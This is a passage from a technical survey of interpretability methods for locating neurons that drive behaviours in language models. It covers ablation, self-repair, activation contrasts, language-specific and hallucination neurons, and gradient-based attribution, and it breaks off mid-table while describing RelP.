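Testing neurons one at a time can miss all the neurons that matter. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1, and a later part of the model computes min(1, A + B), which a ReLU layer can build as 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B). The logit difference is 4 times the result. Either neuron alone is enough to produce the full difference of 4, so setting just one to zero changes nothing. If the later part instead computes max(0, A + B − 1), the model needs both neurons, and activating only one gives a difference of 0.

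| Neurons left active | Logit difference if either is enough | Logit difference if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A only | 4 | 0 |
| B only | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If neurons A and B can each produce a behaviour on their own, ablating only one of them doesn't change the behaviour. Someone who tests them separately will conclude that both are irrelevant, although ablating them together removes it entirely.

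Detecting the problem requires both scores from the previous section. The set containing just A has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because B produces the full output when A is gone. The set with both neurons has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

A different experiment starts from an input on which A and B are both 0 and restores one of them to 1. If either is enough, the logit difference rises from 0 to 4, so the experiment finds each neuron separately. If the effect requires both, restoring one does nothing, whereas ablating one in the original run removes the effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore combine the two experiments in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In the models they studied, "either is enough" arrangements typically linked backup routes for the same function.

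Testing every combination of neurons is impractical, since Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs alone. Many search methods instead remove components one at a time and leave out those whose removal does little harm. In the example, such a search would remove whichever neuron it tried first and keep the other, so the result would depend on the order.

### Self-repair in language models

Trained models compensate for ablations. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completed factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top token. They then measured the total effect, which is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers can respond.

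For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers may depend on the ablated one. But ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

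Rushing and Nanda found the same phenomenon, called self-repair, when they ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes ablating a head raised the score. They attributed roughly 30 per cent of self-repair to normalisation.

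Another part came from neurons that counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no backup has switched on.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general comes from components that were already opposing the signal. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and varied how strongly they intervened on the one or two neurons that mattered most to the verdict. A component already opposing the signal should respond in proportion to the intervention, whereas a backup that switches on after damage should do nothing at first and then respond suddenly. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable proportional response, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted to the responses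 at three intervention strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well.

This is good evidence for standing opposition in that task. It is weaker evidence that standing opposition causes all self-repair, because the experiments covered only components whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth, and measured a single answer token. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, three of the ten attention heads did not fit the pattern.

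The same experiments show that one neuron can have a large effect on a behaviour without being necessary for it. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron in layer 18 promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". Swapping its activation between matched true and false statements cut the combined margin in favour of the correct verdicts from 7.78 to 3.67, so the model still preferred the right answer on average.

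A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a neuron does nothing. Rushing and Nanda think that searches for important components can often still work, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they rank near the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. Components of borderline importance are more likely to be misclassified.

### Searching for sufficient conditions

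WASD, a method from March 2026, searches directly for sufficiency. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, look for a small set of conditions, each of which fixes one unit at one activation. They call such a set a rule. To test a rule $r$ on a prompt $x$, they delete or replace parts of the prompt and measure how often the model's output $f$ stays the same:

$$\text{precision}(r,x) = P_{x'}\big[f(x' \mid r) = f(x)\big],$$

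where $x'$ is an edited version of the prompt and $f(x' \mid r)$ is the output with the rule in force. A rule counts as sufficient if its precision reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.9. If a model calls a film review positive, for instance, and still does so on 92 of 100 edited versions while the rule is in force, the precision is 0.92.

The search has four steps:

1. Run the edited prompts through Circuit Tracer, an existing tool that estimates how much each unit contributes to the output.
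2. For each unit, take the highest activation on those prompts and multiply it by 6.5. This is the value at which a rule would fix the unit.
3. Starting with the largest average contribution, add conditions one at a time, keeping only those that raise precision, until it reaches 0.9.
4. Try removing each condition, and leave it out if precision stays at or above 0.9.

WASD fixes units in Circuit Tracer's replacement model rather than the language model's own neurons. These units belong to components that replace parts of the original model and are trained to imitate them.

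On Gemma-2-2B, the rules averaged 1.53 units with 92 per cent precision for sentiment classification, and 2.82 units with 93 per cent precision for completing factual statements. Fixing the three units with the largest estimated contributions reached only 46 and 48 per cent on the two tasks, even with a multiplier tuned for that purpose. Fixing the top ten in the sentiment task reached only 31 per cent, so a large estimated contribution does not make a unit sufficient.

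Yu and colleagues also used a handful of Chinese prompts to find a rule that would keep the output in Chinese, then applied it to English prompts. The model wrote Chinese 89 per cent of the time with the rule, compared with 60 per cent when they used prompting. The Chinese text also matched the meaning of the English prompts slightly better than it did with prompting.

However, the factor of 6.5 makes it hard to tell what these rules explain. Fixing a unit far above its highest recorded activation shows that it can force an output, but the model may normally produce that output in another way. Yu and colleagues recognise that too large a factor would only show which output a single unit promotes most. They chose the factor by searching for the best precision, which does not rule out this problem, particularly since many rules contain only one unit. Precision also doesn't measure whether the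 model needs those units to produce the output. A precision of 92 per cent is less impressive if 70 per cent of the edited prompts would have given the same output anyway.

### Whether finding a behaviour shows where to change it

Researchers often support a claim about where a behaviour is located in a model by changing the model at that location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce.

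The researchers located each fact by causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned. If the probability of "Seattle" rose to 0.5, for example, restoring those layers would have recovered about 54 per cent of the loss.

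They then changed the facts with ROME, a method that rewrites the down-projection matrix of one MLP layer. Edits did not work best in the layers with large tracing effects, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Other kinds of edit, including erasing or strengthening a fact, gave broadly similar results.

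Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing finds which representations carry the information, which may not be where a change would be most effective, so their results don't mean that causal tracing is wrong. ROME succeeded at almost every layer they tried, perhaps because an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned the stronger claim that a few "knowledge neurons" store a fact. They applied the method behind that claim to grammar in BERT, a 2018 language model, and found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely across many sentences. Yet suppressing the neurons the method found changed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices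 between a correct and an incorrect word. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which often but not always comes before plural nouns, so it seemed to track which words occur together as well as grammar.

Niu and colleagues found ROME's edits similarly shallow. After an edit that changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu's team agreed with Hase's team that the value of causal tracing had been exaggerated, but disagreed that understanding a model better may not help people control it. They thought the mistake was changing only the MLP layers and ignoring the rest of the computation.

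A later test cast more doubt on the idea that successful edits confirm a location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) revisited an experiment that had linked truthful answers to 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads. With the original steering method, the 16 heads worked much better than random ones. But when the researchers trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the original 16, and nearly as well as fine-tuning without restricting the heads. They then tested 24 heads one at a time, and five worked equally well.

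The result applies less directly to neurons. A trained edit to one of these heads can choose among vectors in 128 dimensions, whereas changing a neuron's activation only rescales a fixed output vector, which leaves less freedom to create a new behaviour at an arbitrary place. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that any successful steering may work through routes the model does not normally use, so a comparison with other neurons is still necessary.

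Whether locating a behaviour helps in practice also seems to depend on the model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning on human corrections with a version that changed only the layers where the researchers had located an agent's failures. Across five model families, ordinary fine-tuning was usually hard to beat. It passed every test in nine of the ten runs outside the Qwen family. In all three Qwen runs, however, it failed the test of whether the model kept its existing behaviour, and the model began asking questions that had already been answered.

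## Finding neurons by comparing activations

The method that takes the least compute to find candidate neurons for a behaviour is to compare the model's activations on texts that show the behaviour with its activations on texts that do not. This requires only forward passes, in which the model processes text as usual, and no gradients. In published studies, changing the candidate neurons has had effects on the behaviour that range from large to none.

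### Differences in mean activation

Let $P^+$ be a set of prompts with the behaviour, $P^-$ a set without it, and $a_j(x)$ the activation of neuron $j$ on prompt $x$. The simplest score for the neuron is

$$d_j = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{x\in P^+} a_j(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|P^-|}\sum_{x\in P^-} a_j(x).$$

This is the subtraction that gives a difference vector, applied to one neuron at a time.

A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so the researcher must decide which to use. The usual choice is the activation at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first token of its answer there and attention can bring in information from the whole prompt. This works better for choices the model makes immediately, such as which language to answer in, than for behaviour that appears three sentences later. Common alternatives are to average the activations over all tokens or take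 the highest one.

Researchers then rank the neurons by the absolute size of $d_j$, because a gated neuron can act through negative activations too. Neurons whose activations vary widely for any reason tend to have large raw differences. Neural FOXP2, a method that makes Hindi or Spanish a model's default language, corrects for this by dividing each difference by the sum of the neuron's standard deviations in the two sets (Saha, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). A difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each set then scores 2, while a difference of 4 with a standard deviation of 8 in each set scores 0.25.

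Neurons that fire on everything need separate treatment. Subtracting the means should cancel them out, but it does so poorly when there are few prompts. If a neuron's activation is about 40 on any text, with a standard deviation of 4, the difference between two means of 16 prompts each has a standard error of $4\sqrt{2/16}$, or about 1.4. A gap larger than that appears by chance about a third of the time, and it can rank the neuron above one that reliably goes from 0 to 1. The usual remedy is to run the model on varied, unrelated text and drop the neurons that are highly active on nearly all of it. The unfiltered set can be large. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) collected neurons that stayed active throughout every sentence of a language, and found many that overlapped between languages.

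Even a perfectly measured difference in activation does not show how a neuron affects the output. Suppose a model answers French questions in French and English questions in English, and we measure the logit of "Le" minus the logit of "The" for the first word of the answer. Suppose also that each neuron's effect on this logit difference, including its effect through later layers, is proportional to its activation.

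| Neuron | Mean on French prompts | Mean on English prompts | Difference | Effect per unit of activation | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 4.5 | −4.0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Neuron A has by far the largest difference in activation but no effect. It might respond to accented letters, which the later layers use for spelling but not for choosing a language. Neuron C ranks second, although B has three times its effect. Neuron D ranks last, but setting it to zero on French prompts would lower the logit difference by 3.0, more than ablating any of the others. It promotes "Le" on both kinds of prompt, so comparing its activations between them nearly misses it. The fifth column is the one that matters for controlling the model, and computing it requires an intervention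 or a gradient.

### How the prompts create false hits

Neuron A at least responds to something French. Other neurons reach the top of the list because the two sets of prompts differ in some unintended way.

Topic is the most obvious case. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on text about cooking and 1 on text about sport, in any language. If 90 per cent of the French prompts and 10 per cent of the English ones are about cooking, and the rest are about sport, its mean activation is 5.5 on the French prompts and 1.5 on the English ones. The difference of 4.0 is twice that of neuron B. If the share of cooking prompts were the same in both languages, the difference would be zero.

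Differences in length and wording have the same effect. If the French prompts average 30 tokens and the English ones 20, a neuron whose activation grows by 0.1 with each position will differ by an average of 1.0 at the last token. If every French prompt opens with a polite request and the English ones are blunt, neurons for politeness will look like neurons for French.

Translating each prompt gives both sets the same meanings, which removes the difference in topic and most of the difference in tone. Translation cannot remove features that always come with the behaviour, such as the accents, and translations often differ in length from the original prompts.

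### Scoring each neuron as a classifier

A few extreme values can also produce a large mean. A neuron with an activation of 40 on one French prompt and 0 on nine others has a mean of 4. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, avoided this problem by measuring how well each neuron works alone as a classifier. They sorted the sentences by the neuron's activation, from highest to lowest, and computed its average precision. At each sentence that contains the concept, this method calculates the share of sentences up to and including that one that contain it. The average of those shares is the average precision.

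Suppose three of six sentences are about dogs, and the sorted order is dog, dog, other, dog, other, other. At the three dog sentences, the share of sentences so far that are about dogs is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average precision is about 0.92. A perfect neuron scores 1, and a useless one scores roughly the proportion of dog sentences in the set. Suau and his co-authors called the highest scorers "expert units".

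For each sentence, they used the neuron's highest activation on any token so that sentence length would not matter. This only partly works, because a longer sentence has more chances to produce a high value. If a neuron exceeds some level on a random 2 per cent of tokens, its maximum exceeds that level in 18 per cent of 10-token sentences and 64 per cent of 50-token ones.

Their dataset also shows how much wording matters. For 1,344 concepts, the negative sentences lacked the keyword. For another 297, they contained the same keyword in a different sense, as with "note" for a reminder and "note" in music. In RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, the best neuron scored above 0.90 for almost every concept when the negatives lacked the keyword. When they contained it, the best scores varied widely, so many experts probably responded to the keyword itself rather than its meaning.

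Some of these units can still steer the model's output. Suau and colleagues activated 50 football experts in GPT-2 large, out of 414,720 units that included attention-layer outputs as well as MLP neurons. The model then continued the opening of a machine-learning abstract with text about coaches and shooting skills. *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021) describes the intervention as fixing the top experts, whatever the input, at the values they typically have when the concept is present.

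Researchers at Apple later used experts to compare models with people. *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two concepts are in the model by how much their expert sets overlap. For the first version of the paper, *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025), the researchers settled on 400 sentences containing each concept and 1,000 about other concepts, all written by a language model. Across eight different samples of sentences, the expert sets for a concept had a Jaccard similarity (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of about 0.8.

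In Pythia 12B, an open model, these overlaps had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of how similar the words in 1,000 pairs are. Agreement between people was 0.84. Comparing the model's final-layer vectors for the single words gave a correlation of at most 0.25. The experts also reflected categories. Of those shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42 per cent were also experts for "animal", compared with less than 9 per cent in two baselines.

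Topic may account for some of this agreement, since sentences about cats and sentences about dogs share much of their vocabulary. The Apple researchers found a related problem when they enlarged the negative set. The experts became less stable at strict thresholds, possibly because some sentences about cats mention dogs.

### Neurons for particular languages

Much of the work on selective neurons concerns language switching, where text with and without the behaviour is easy to collect. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used only how often each neuron fires. For each language $k$ they measured the share of tokens $p^k$ on which the neuron's value was positive, rescaled these shares so that they added up to 1, and computed their entropy:

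$$q^k = \frac{p^k}{\sum_m p^m}, \qquad H = -\sum_k q^k \ln q^k.$$

If a neuron fires on 60 per cent of French tokens and 10 per cent each of English and Japanese tokens, the rescaled shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.74. A neuron that fires equally often in all three languages has the maximum entropy, 1.10. Tang and colleagues kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they fired often enough in at least one language. In gated models they looked only at the gate's output, not the full activation.

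In LLaMA-2 70B, this method found about 23,000 neurons, mostly in the first and last few layers. Setting the Chinese ones to zero lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, whereas zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Zeroing the Chinese neurons also lowered the rating of French answers, from 4.19 to 3.56, so they were not entirely specific to Chinese. To steer the model, the researchers raised a language's neurons to their average value in that language. This increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40 to 99 per cent.

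They found just 836 English neurons, against about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and guessed that a model trained mostly on English needs few. A later paper, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), suggests instead that the entropy score misses English neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the English neurons selected by entropy did no measurable damage to English. Firing rates don't measure how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron whose value is always about 5 on English and about 1 on everything else fires on every token of every language, so it gets the maximum entropy.

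The 2026 method compares whole distributions of values. For two languages with densities $p_k(v)$ and $p_m(v)$, it computes

$$S(k,m) = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\,p_m(v)\big)\,dv,$$

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. It selects neurons for which one language, or a small group, overlaps little with all the others. The researchers replaced the values of the English neurons chosen this way with their mean in the other languages. The loss on English Wikipedia text rose by 1.47, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by 77 per cent. Averaged over seven languages, each neuron did 4.9 times as much damage to its own language as a neuron chosen by entropy. Chinese was the exception. Its own neurons had almost no effect, but ablating those it shared with Japanese raised the loss on Chinese by 1.24.

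Chinese and Japanese share characters, so these neurons might follow the script rather than the language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote Hindi and other languages in Latin letters and repeated the entropy selection. In Llama-3.2-1B, the neurons selected for romanised Hindi were almost entirely different from those for Hindi in Devanagari, and they did not match the English ones either. Shuffling the word order, by contrast, left most of the selected neurons in place. Many of the neurons that the method labels "Hindi" therefore respond to the Devanagari script.

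Such neurons can still control the output. When Verma and colleagues set the neurons specific to native-script Hindi to their average values on English text, the model switched to fluent English. Perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss, dropped to 0.31 of its original value, so judged by perplexity alone, the intervention would have seemed to improve the model's Hindi.

Neural FOXP2 compares activations and also tests each feature's effect on the output. The "language neurons" that Saha and colleagues look for are features of an SAE-like dictionary they train for each layer, not MLP neurons. They write prompts with the same meaning in English, Hindi and Spanish and compute each feature's standardised difference in activation between languages at the last token. Then they raise the feature slightly and measure the change in the total probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English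 tokens, over the first three tokens of output. They set negative values of the difference and the effect to zero, then multiply the two to get the final score, so a feature like neuron A would score zero.

In LLaMA-3 8B, without any steering, English tokens had the advantage by 0.55.

| Method | Hindi minus English probability |
|---|---|
| No change | −0.55 |
| Random features | −0.49 |
| Instruction to answer in Hindi | −0.23 |
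| Selected features only | −0.01 |
| Full method | +0.30 |

The full method also restricts steering to the directions in which the features change most consistently between languages, and weakens an English direction. Performance on other tasks hardly changed. The researchers identify Hindi tokens partly by their script, so the measure may reflect the use of Devanagari letters as much as the use of Hindi.

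### Sparse classifiers and hallucination

Instead of scoring neurons one by one, a researcher can train a classifier on all of them together and keep those it relies on. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did this for hallucinations, plausible answers that are false. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each of many trivia questions, and keep 1,000 questions that the model always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong.
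2. Mark the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as a name, as opposed to filler like "The answer is".
3. For each neuron, divide the length of its contribution by the length of the whole layer's output. Average this ratio over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens.
4. Train a classifier to tell the answer tokens of false responses apart from everything else, including the answer tokens of correct responses.

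The last step guards against some false hits, such as neurons that respond to any answer or to filler, but it cannot rule out all of them. For example, a neuron that responds to rare names might pass, because questions that a model always gets wrong probably involve rarer names.

The classifier is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the weights to the quantity that training minimises. This drives most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, they made up 0.02 per thousand of the model's neurons, or about nine.

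In Gemma-3-27B, the classifier judged 83.6 per cent of trivia answers correctly, compared with 65.2 per cent for one trained on the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, the figures were 95.9 and 58.2 per cent. The classifier transferred less well in Llama-3.1-8B, where it was right on only 43.1 per cent of the questions about non-existent things, fewer than with random neurons.

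Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, to follow misleading text in the prompt, and to give up a correct answer when the user objected. The trend was uneven, and in Gemma-3-4B, giving up correct answers first became more common and then less common. The researchers concluded that the neurons encode a tendency to comply rather than factual error.

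Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two models with 4 billion parameters, using somewhat different labelling. The detection result held up, but the causal result was much weaker. Setting nine H-Neurons to zero in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, and accuracy in the medical version of the model fell by 0.9 points. Both changes were statistically significant, and the team counts them as support for a causal role. But if these neurons produced false answers, removing them should have raised accuracy. It may have fallen because the team kept neurons with negative weights as well as positive ones, or because zeroing the neurons damaged the model generally, which they did not test for.

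They also checked whether other neurons could have been selected instead. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had left out. With an L1 penalty, the choice between such neurons is arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) give identical predictions and the same L1 penalty, 2. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, would be 4, 4 and 2, so it favours sharing the weight equally. When Cavus and colleagues switched to L2, at most a quarter of the H-Neurons for any dataset stayed among the top-ranked neurons.

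Retraining on resampled data gave sets of neurons with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.45 to 0.69, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three question collections. However, a classifier trained on trivia also worked on biomedical questions, giving a false answer a higher score than a correct one in about 87 per cent of pairs. Many correlated neurons carry information about hallucination, and which nine are selected depends partly on chance variation in the data.

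### Moving a probe and moving an answer

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, April 2026) shows that what a model represents can differ greatly from what it outputs. Harada and Hamada gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a standard personality questionnaire and asked it which of five traits, such as Extraversion, each statement belonged to. They ranked neurons for each trait by average precision, using each neuron's value before the nonlinearity at the last token. They also trained a probe to identify the trait from the residual stream.

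At layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, the researchers took the 30 per cent of neurons most selective for a target trait and set them to the 99th percentile of their usual values. They set the neurons for the statement's true trait to the 1st percentile. For some traits, the probe then predicted the target trait in more than 80 per cent of cases, and it rarely predicted any other wrong trait. When the researchers only lowered the true trait's neurons, the probe's predictions were mostly spread across the remaining traits.

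The model's own answers were harder to change. When Harada and Hamada changed 30 per cent of the neurons in the whole model, roughly 138,000 per trait, the model named the target trait in at most about half of the cases. Extraversion was the easiest to induce, and attempts to induce Agreeableness or Negative Emotionality often produced "Extraversion" instead. Changing layer 16 alone, which had been enough to redirect the probe, almost never produced the target answer.

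The gap makes sense because the probe takes its input directly from the layer where the researchers intervened, while the rest of the model can still offset the change before it answers. Even the weaker result concerns only a one-word label, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons would make the model write in a more extraverted way. The set is also only loosely selective, since it contains nearly a third of all neurons.

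Fine-tuning can also change a neuron's effect on behaviour without changing its selectivity much. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) found neurons that separated two classes of prompts about equally well in a base model and its fine-tuned version, but changed behaviour only in the fine-tuned version.

Researchers can also use forward passes to measure a neuron's effect, by switching it off instead of comparing activations. This takes many runs, one for every neuron on every example. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, reduced this to about one per neuron by averaging the final-layer vectors of many texts about a concept into a single vector. They fed that vector to GPT-2 large as if it were a word, zeroed each neuron in turn, and recorded how the probabilities of chosen words changed. However, the first layer never receives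 such a vector from ordinary text, and the calculation goes straight from the neuron's layer to the output, so it leaves out what the layers in between would have done.

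## Finding neurons with gradients

A neuron can fire strongly on French text and still have no influence on which language a model writes. Ablating the neuron would show this, but a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and each ablation takes a separate run. Gradients give an estimate of every ablation's effect at once. These estimates are sometimes badly wrong, and researchers have proposed several corrections.

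### Activation change times gradient

Let $m$ be the output that a researcher wants to explain, such as a logit difference, and let $a$ be a neuron's activation. Replacing $a$ with another value $a'$ changes the output by $m(a') - m(a)$. If the change is small, the graph of $m$ is nearly a straight line between the two values, so

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

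This is a first-order estimate: it uses the slope at $a$ and ignores curvature. For zero ablation, $a'$ is 0 and the predicted change is $-a$ times the slope, so the neuron's estimated contribution is its activation times the gradient. For a swap, $a'$ is the neuron's activation on a contrasting prompt. The estimate for the example neuron in the first section used the slope at zero. With the slope at the neuron's actual activation, the estimate is 0.404, again close to the true 0.402. The last column of the table of French and English prompts in the previous section contains the same kind of estimate.

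The method takes little compute because it uses backpropagation, the algorithm used to train these models. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers, which gives the slope for every activation in a single backward pass. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses these slopes to estimate the effect of every possible swap between two prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. In GPT-2 XL, swapping each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, and Nanda estimates that the gradient method reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000. Swapping each of the model's 307,200 neurons at each position would take about 31 million passes, while the gradient method still needs only three.

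Nanda compared the estimates with real swaps in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for attention heads but poor for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream, where a swap changes a lot at once. A single neuron is a much smaller part of the model, so a straight-line estimate should usually be more accurate for it. Nanda still recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then testing them with real interventions.

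### Flat regions and cancelling effects

Suppose the output depends on a neuron through $f(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ up to 1 and then stays flat. If the activation is 4, ablating the neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the slope at 4 is 0, so the estimate is 4 × 0 = 0, and a search that uses this score would miss the neuron. Measuring the slope at 0 instead gives 4 × 1 = 4, which is four times the true effect.

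Attention weights often have flat regions of this kind because the softmax can push a weight close to 0 or 1, where small changes in the input hardly move it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared gradient estimates with real swaps in Pythia-12B and found many attention components that the estimates ranked far too low, apparently for this reason. They improved the ranking by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the model. For neurons, they measured activations after the nonlinearity, so the neuron's own flat regions did not affect the estimate.

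Gradient estimates can also be far off when a neuron affects the output by two routes that nearly cancel, because a small error in one route can be large relative to the total. Suppose a neuron adds 5.0 to a logit difference directly and later layers respond by subtracting 4.5, so the true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the later layers' response by 10 per cent, the estimated effect is 5.0 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

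Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and then averaging the absolute values of the scores. Suppose the model in the example has 21 layers and a single layer causes the whole subtraction. Blocking that layer gives a score of 5.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 19 gives 0.05. The formula divides the total by 20, one less than the number of layers, so the score rises from 0.05 to about 0.30.

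Kramár and colleagues tried this correction on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in, with activations swapped in from a prompt about Beijing. The correction greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that the plain score had missed most badly. But cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt, so the correction helps less when researchers average over many prompts, and Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain score for neurons in that case. They also take absolute values before averaging, since a neuron with an effect of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest would otherwise score zero.

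Their procedure uses the scores only to decide the order in which to test neurons with real swaps. They waste one test on a neuron that scores too high, but may never test one that scores too low. To check for missed neurons, they swap random subsets of the remaining neurons and calculate an upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

### Integrated gradients and knowledge neurons

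Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, uses the average slope between the replacement value and the actual activation:

$$\text{IG} = (a - a')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a' + t(a-a')}\,dt.$$

For $\min(a, 1)$ between 0 and 4, the slope is 1 over the first quarter of the range and 0 over the rest. The average slope is 0.25, and 4 × 0.25 gives the true effect of 1. A computer has to approximate the integral by measuring the slope at a limited number of points. With ten steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 4. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other eight, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

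With enough steps, the method is exact for any smooth function of one neuron's activation, so it would also give 0.5 in the example with two cancelling routes. But changing one neuron at a time requires a separate set of passes for each neuron, which loses the speed advantage. A common alternative is to change the input gradually from one prompt's embeddings to the other's, so that all activations change together.

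Arora and colleagues point out that researchers then calculate the scores in different ways. Two studies that both use "integrated gradients" can therefore give the same neuron different scores. Suppose a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 3 in the first step and from 3 to 4 in the second, and the slopes for those steps are 1 and 0. Multiplying each slope by the change in its own step and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. Multiplying the average slope by the total change gives 0.5 × 4 = 2.

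The best-known use of the method on neurons is in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021). They looked for the neurons that BERT uses to fill in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They raised each neuron's activation from 0 to its actual value in 20 steps and used the slope at each step to estimate the neuron's effect on the probability of the correct word. They kept the neurons whose estimated effect was more than a fifth of the largest. Some of these might respond to the wording of the prompt, so the researchers repeated the procedure with about nine phrasings of each fact and kept only the neurons they found with most phrasings.

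This left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct word by 29 per cent, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activations made almost no difference. Those neurons were active on nearly everything, with an average activation of 2.47 on sentences that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random ones. The averages for the knowledge neurons were 0.49 and −0.02.

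These results show that the gradient picked out relevant neurons better than activation alone did. Dai and colleagues adjusted a cutoff until the average was between two and five neurons per fact, so the results do not show that a fact takes up about four. The fall of 29 per cent also left most of the probability in place. Niu and colleagues later found that neurons identified by the same method had little effect on BERT's grammatical choices.

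### One backward pass with RelP

RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs several and can still be imprecise. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted the method from an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, and Arora's group developed it at about the same time. RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged, but during the backward pass it treats parts of each nonlinear step as constants, fixed at their values from the forward pass.

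| Step | Calculation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $x_i / \text{rms}(x)$ | Hold the divisor $\text{rms}(x)$ constant |
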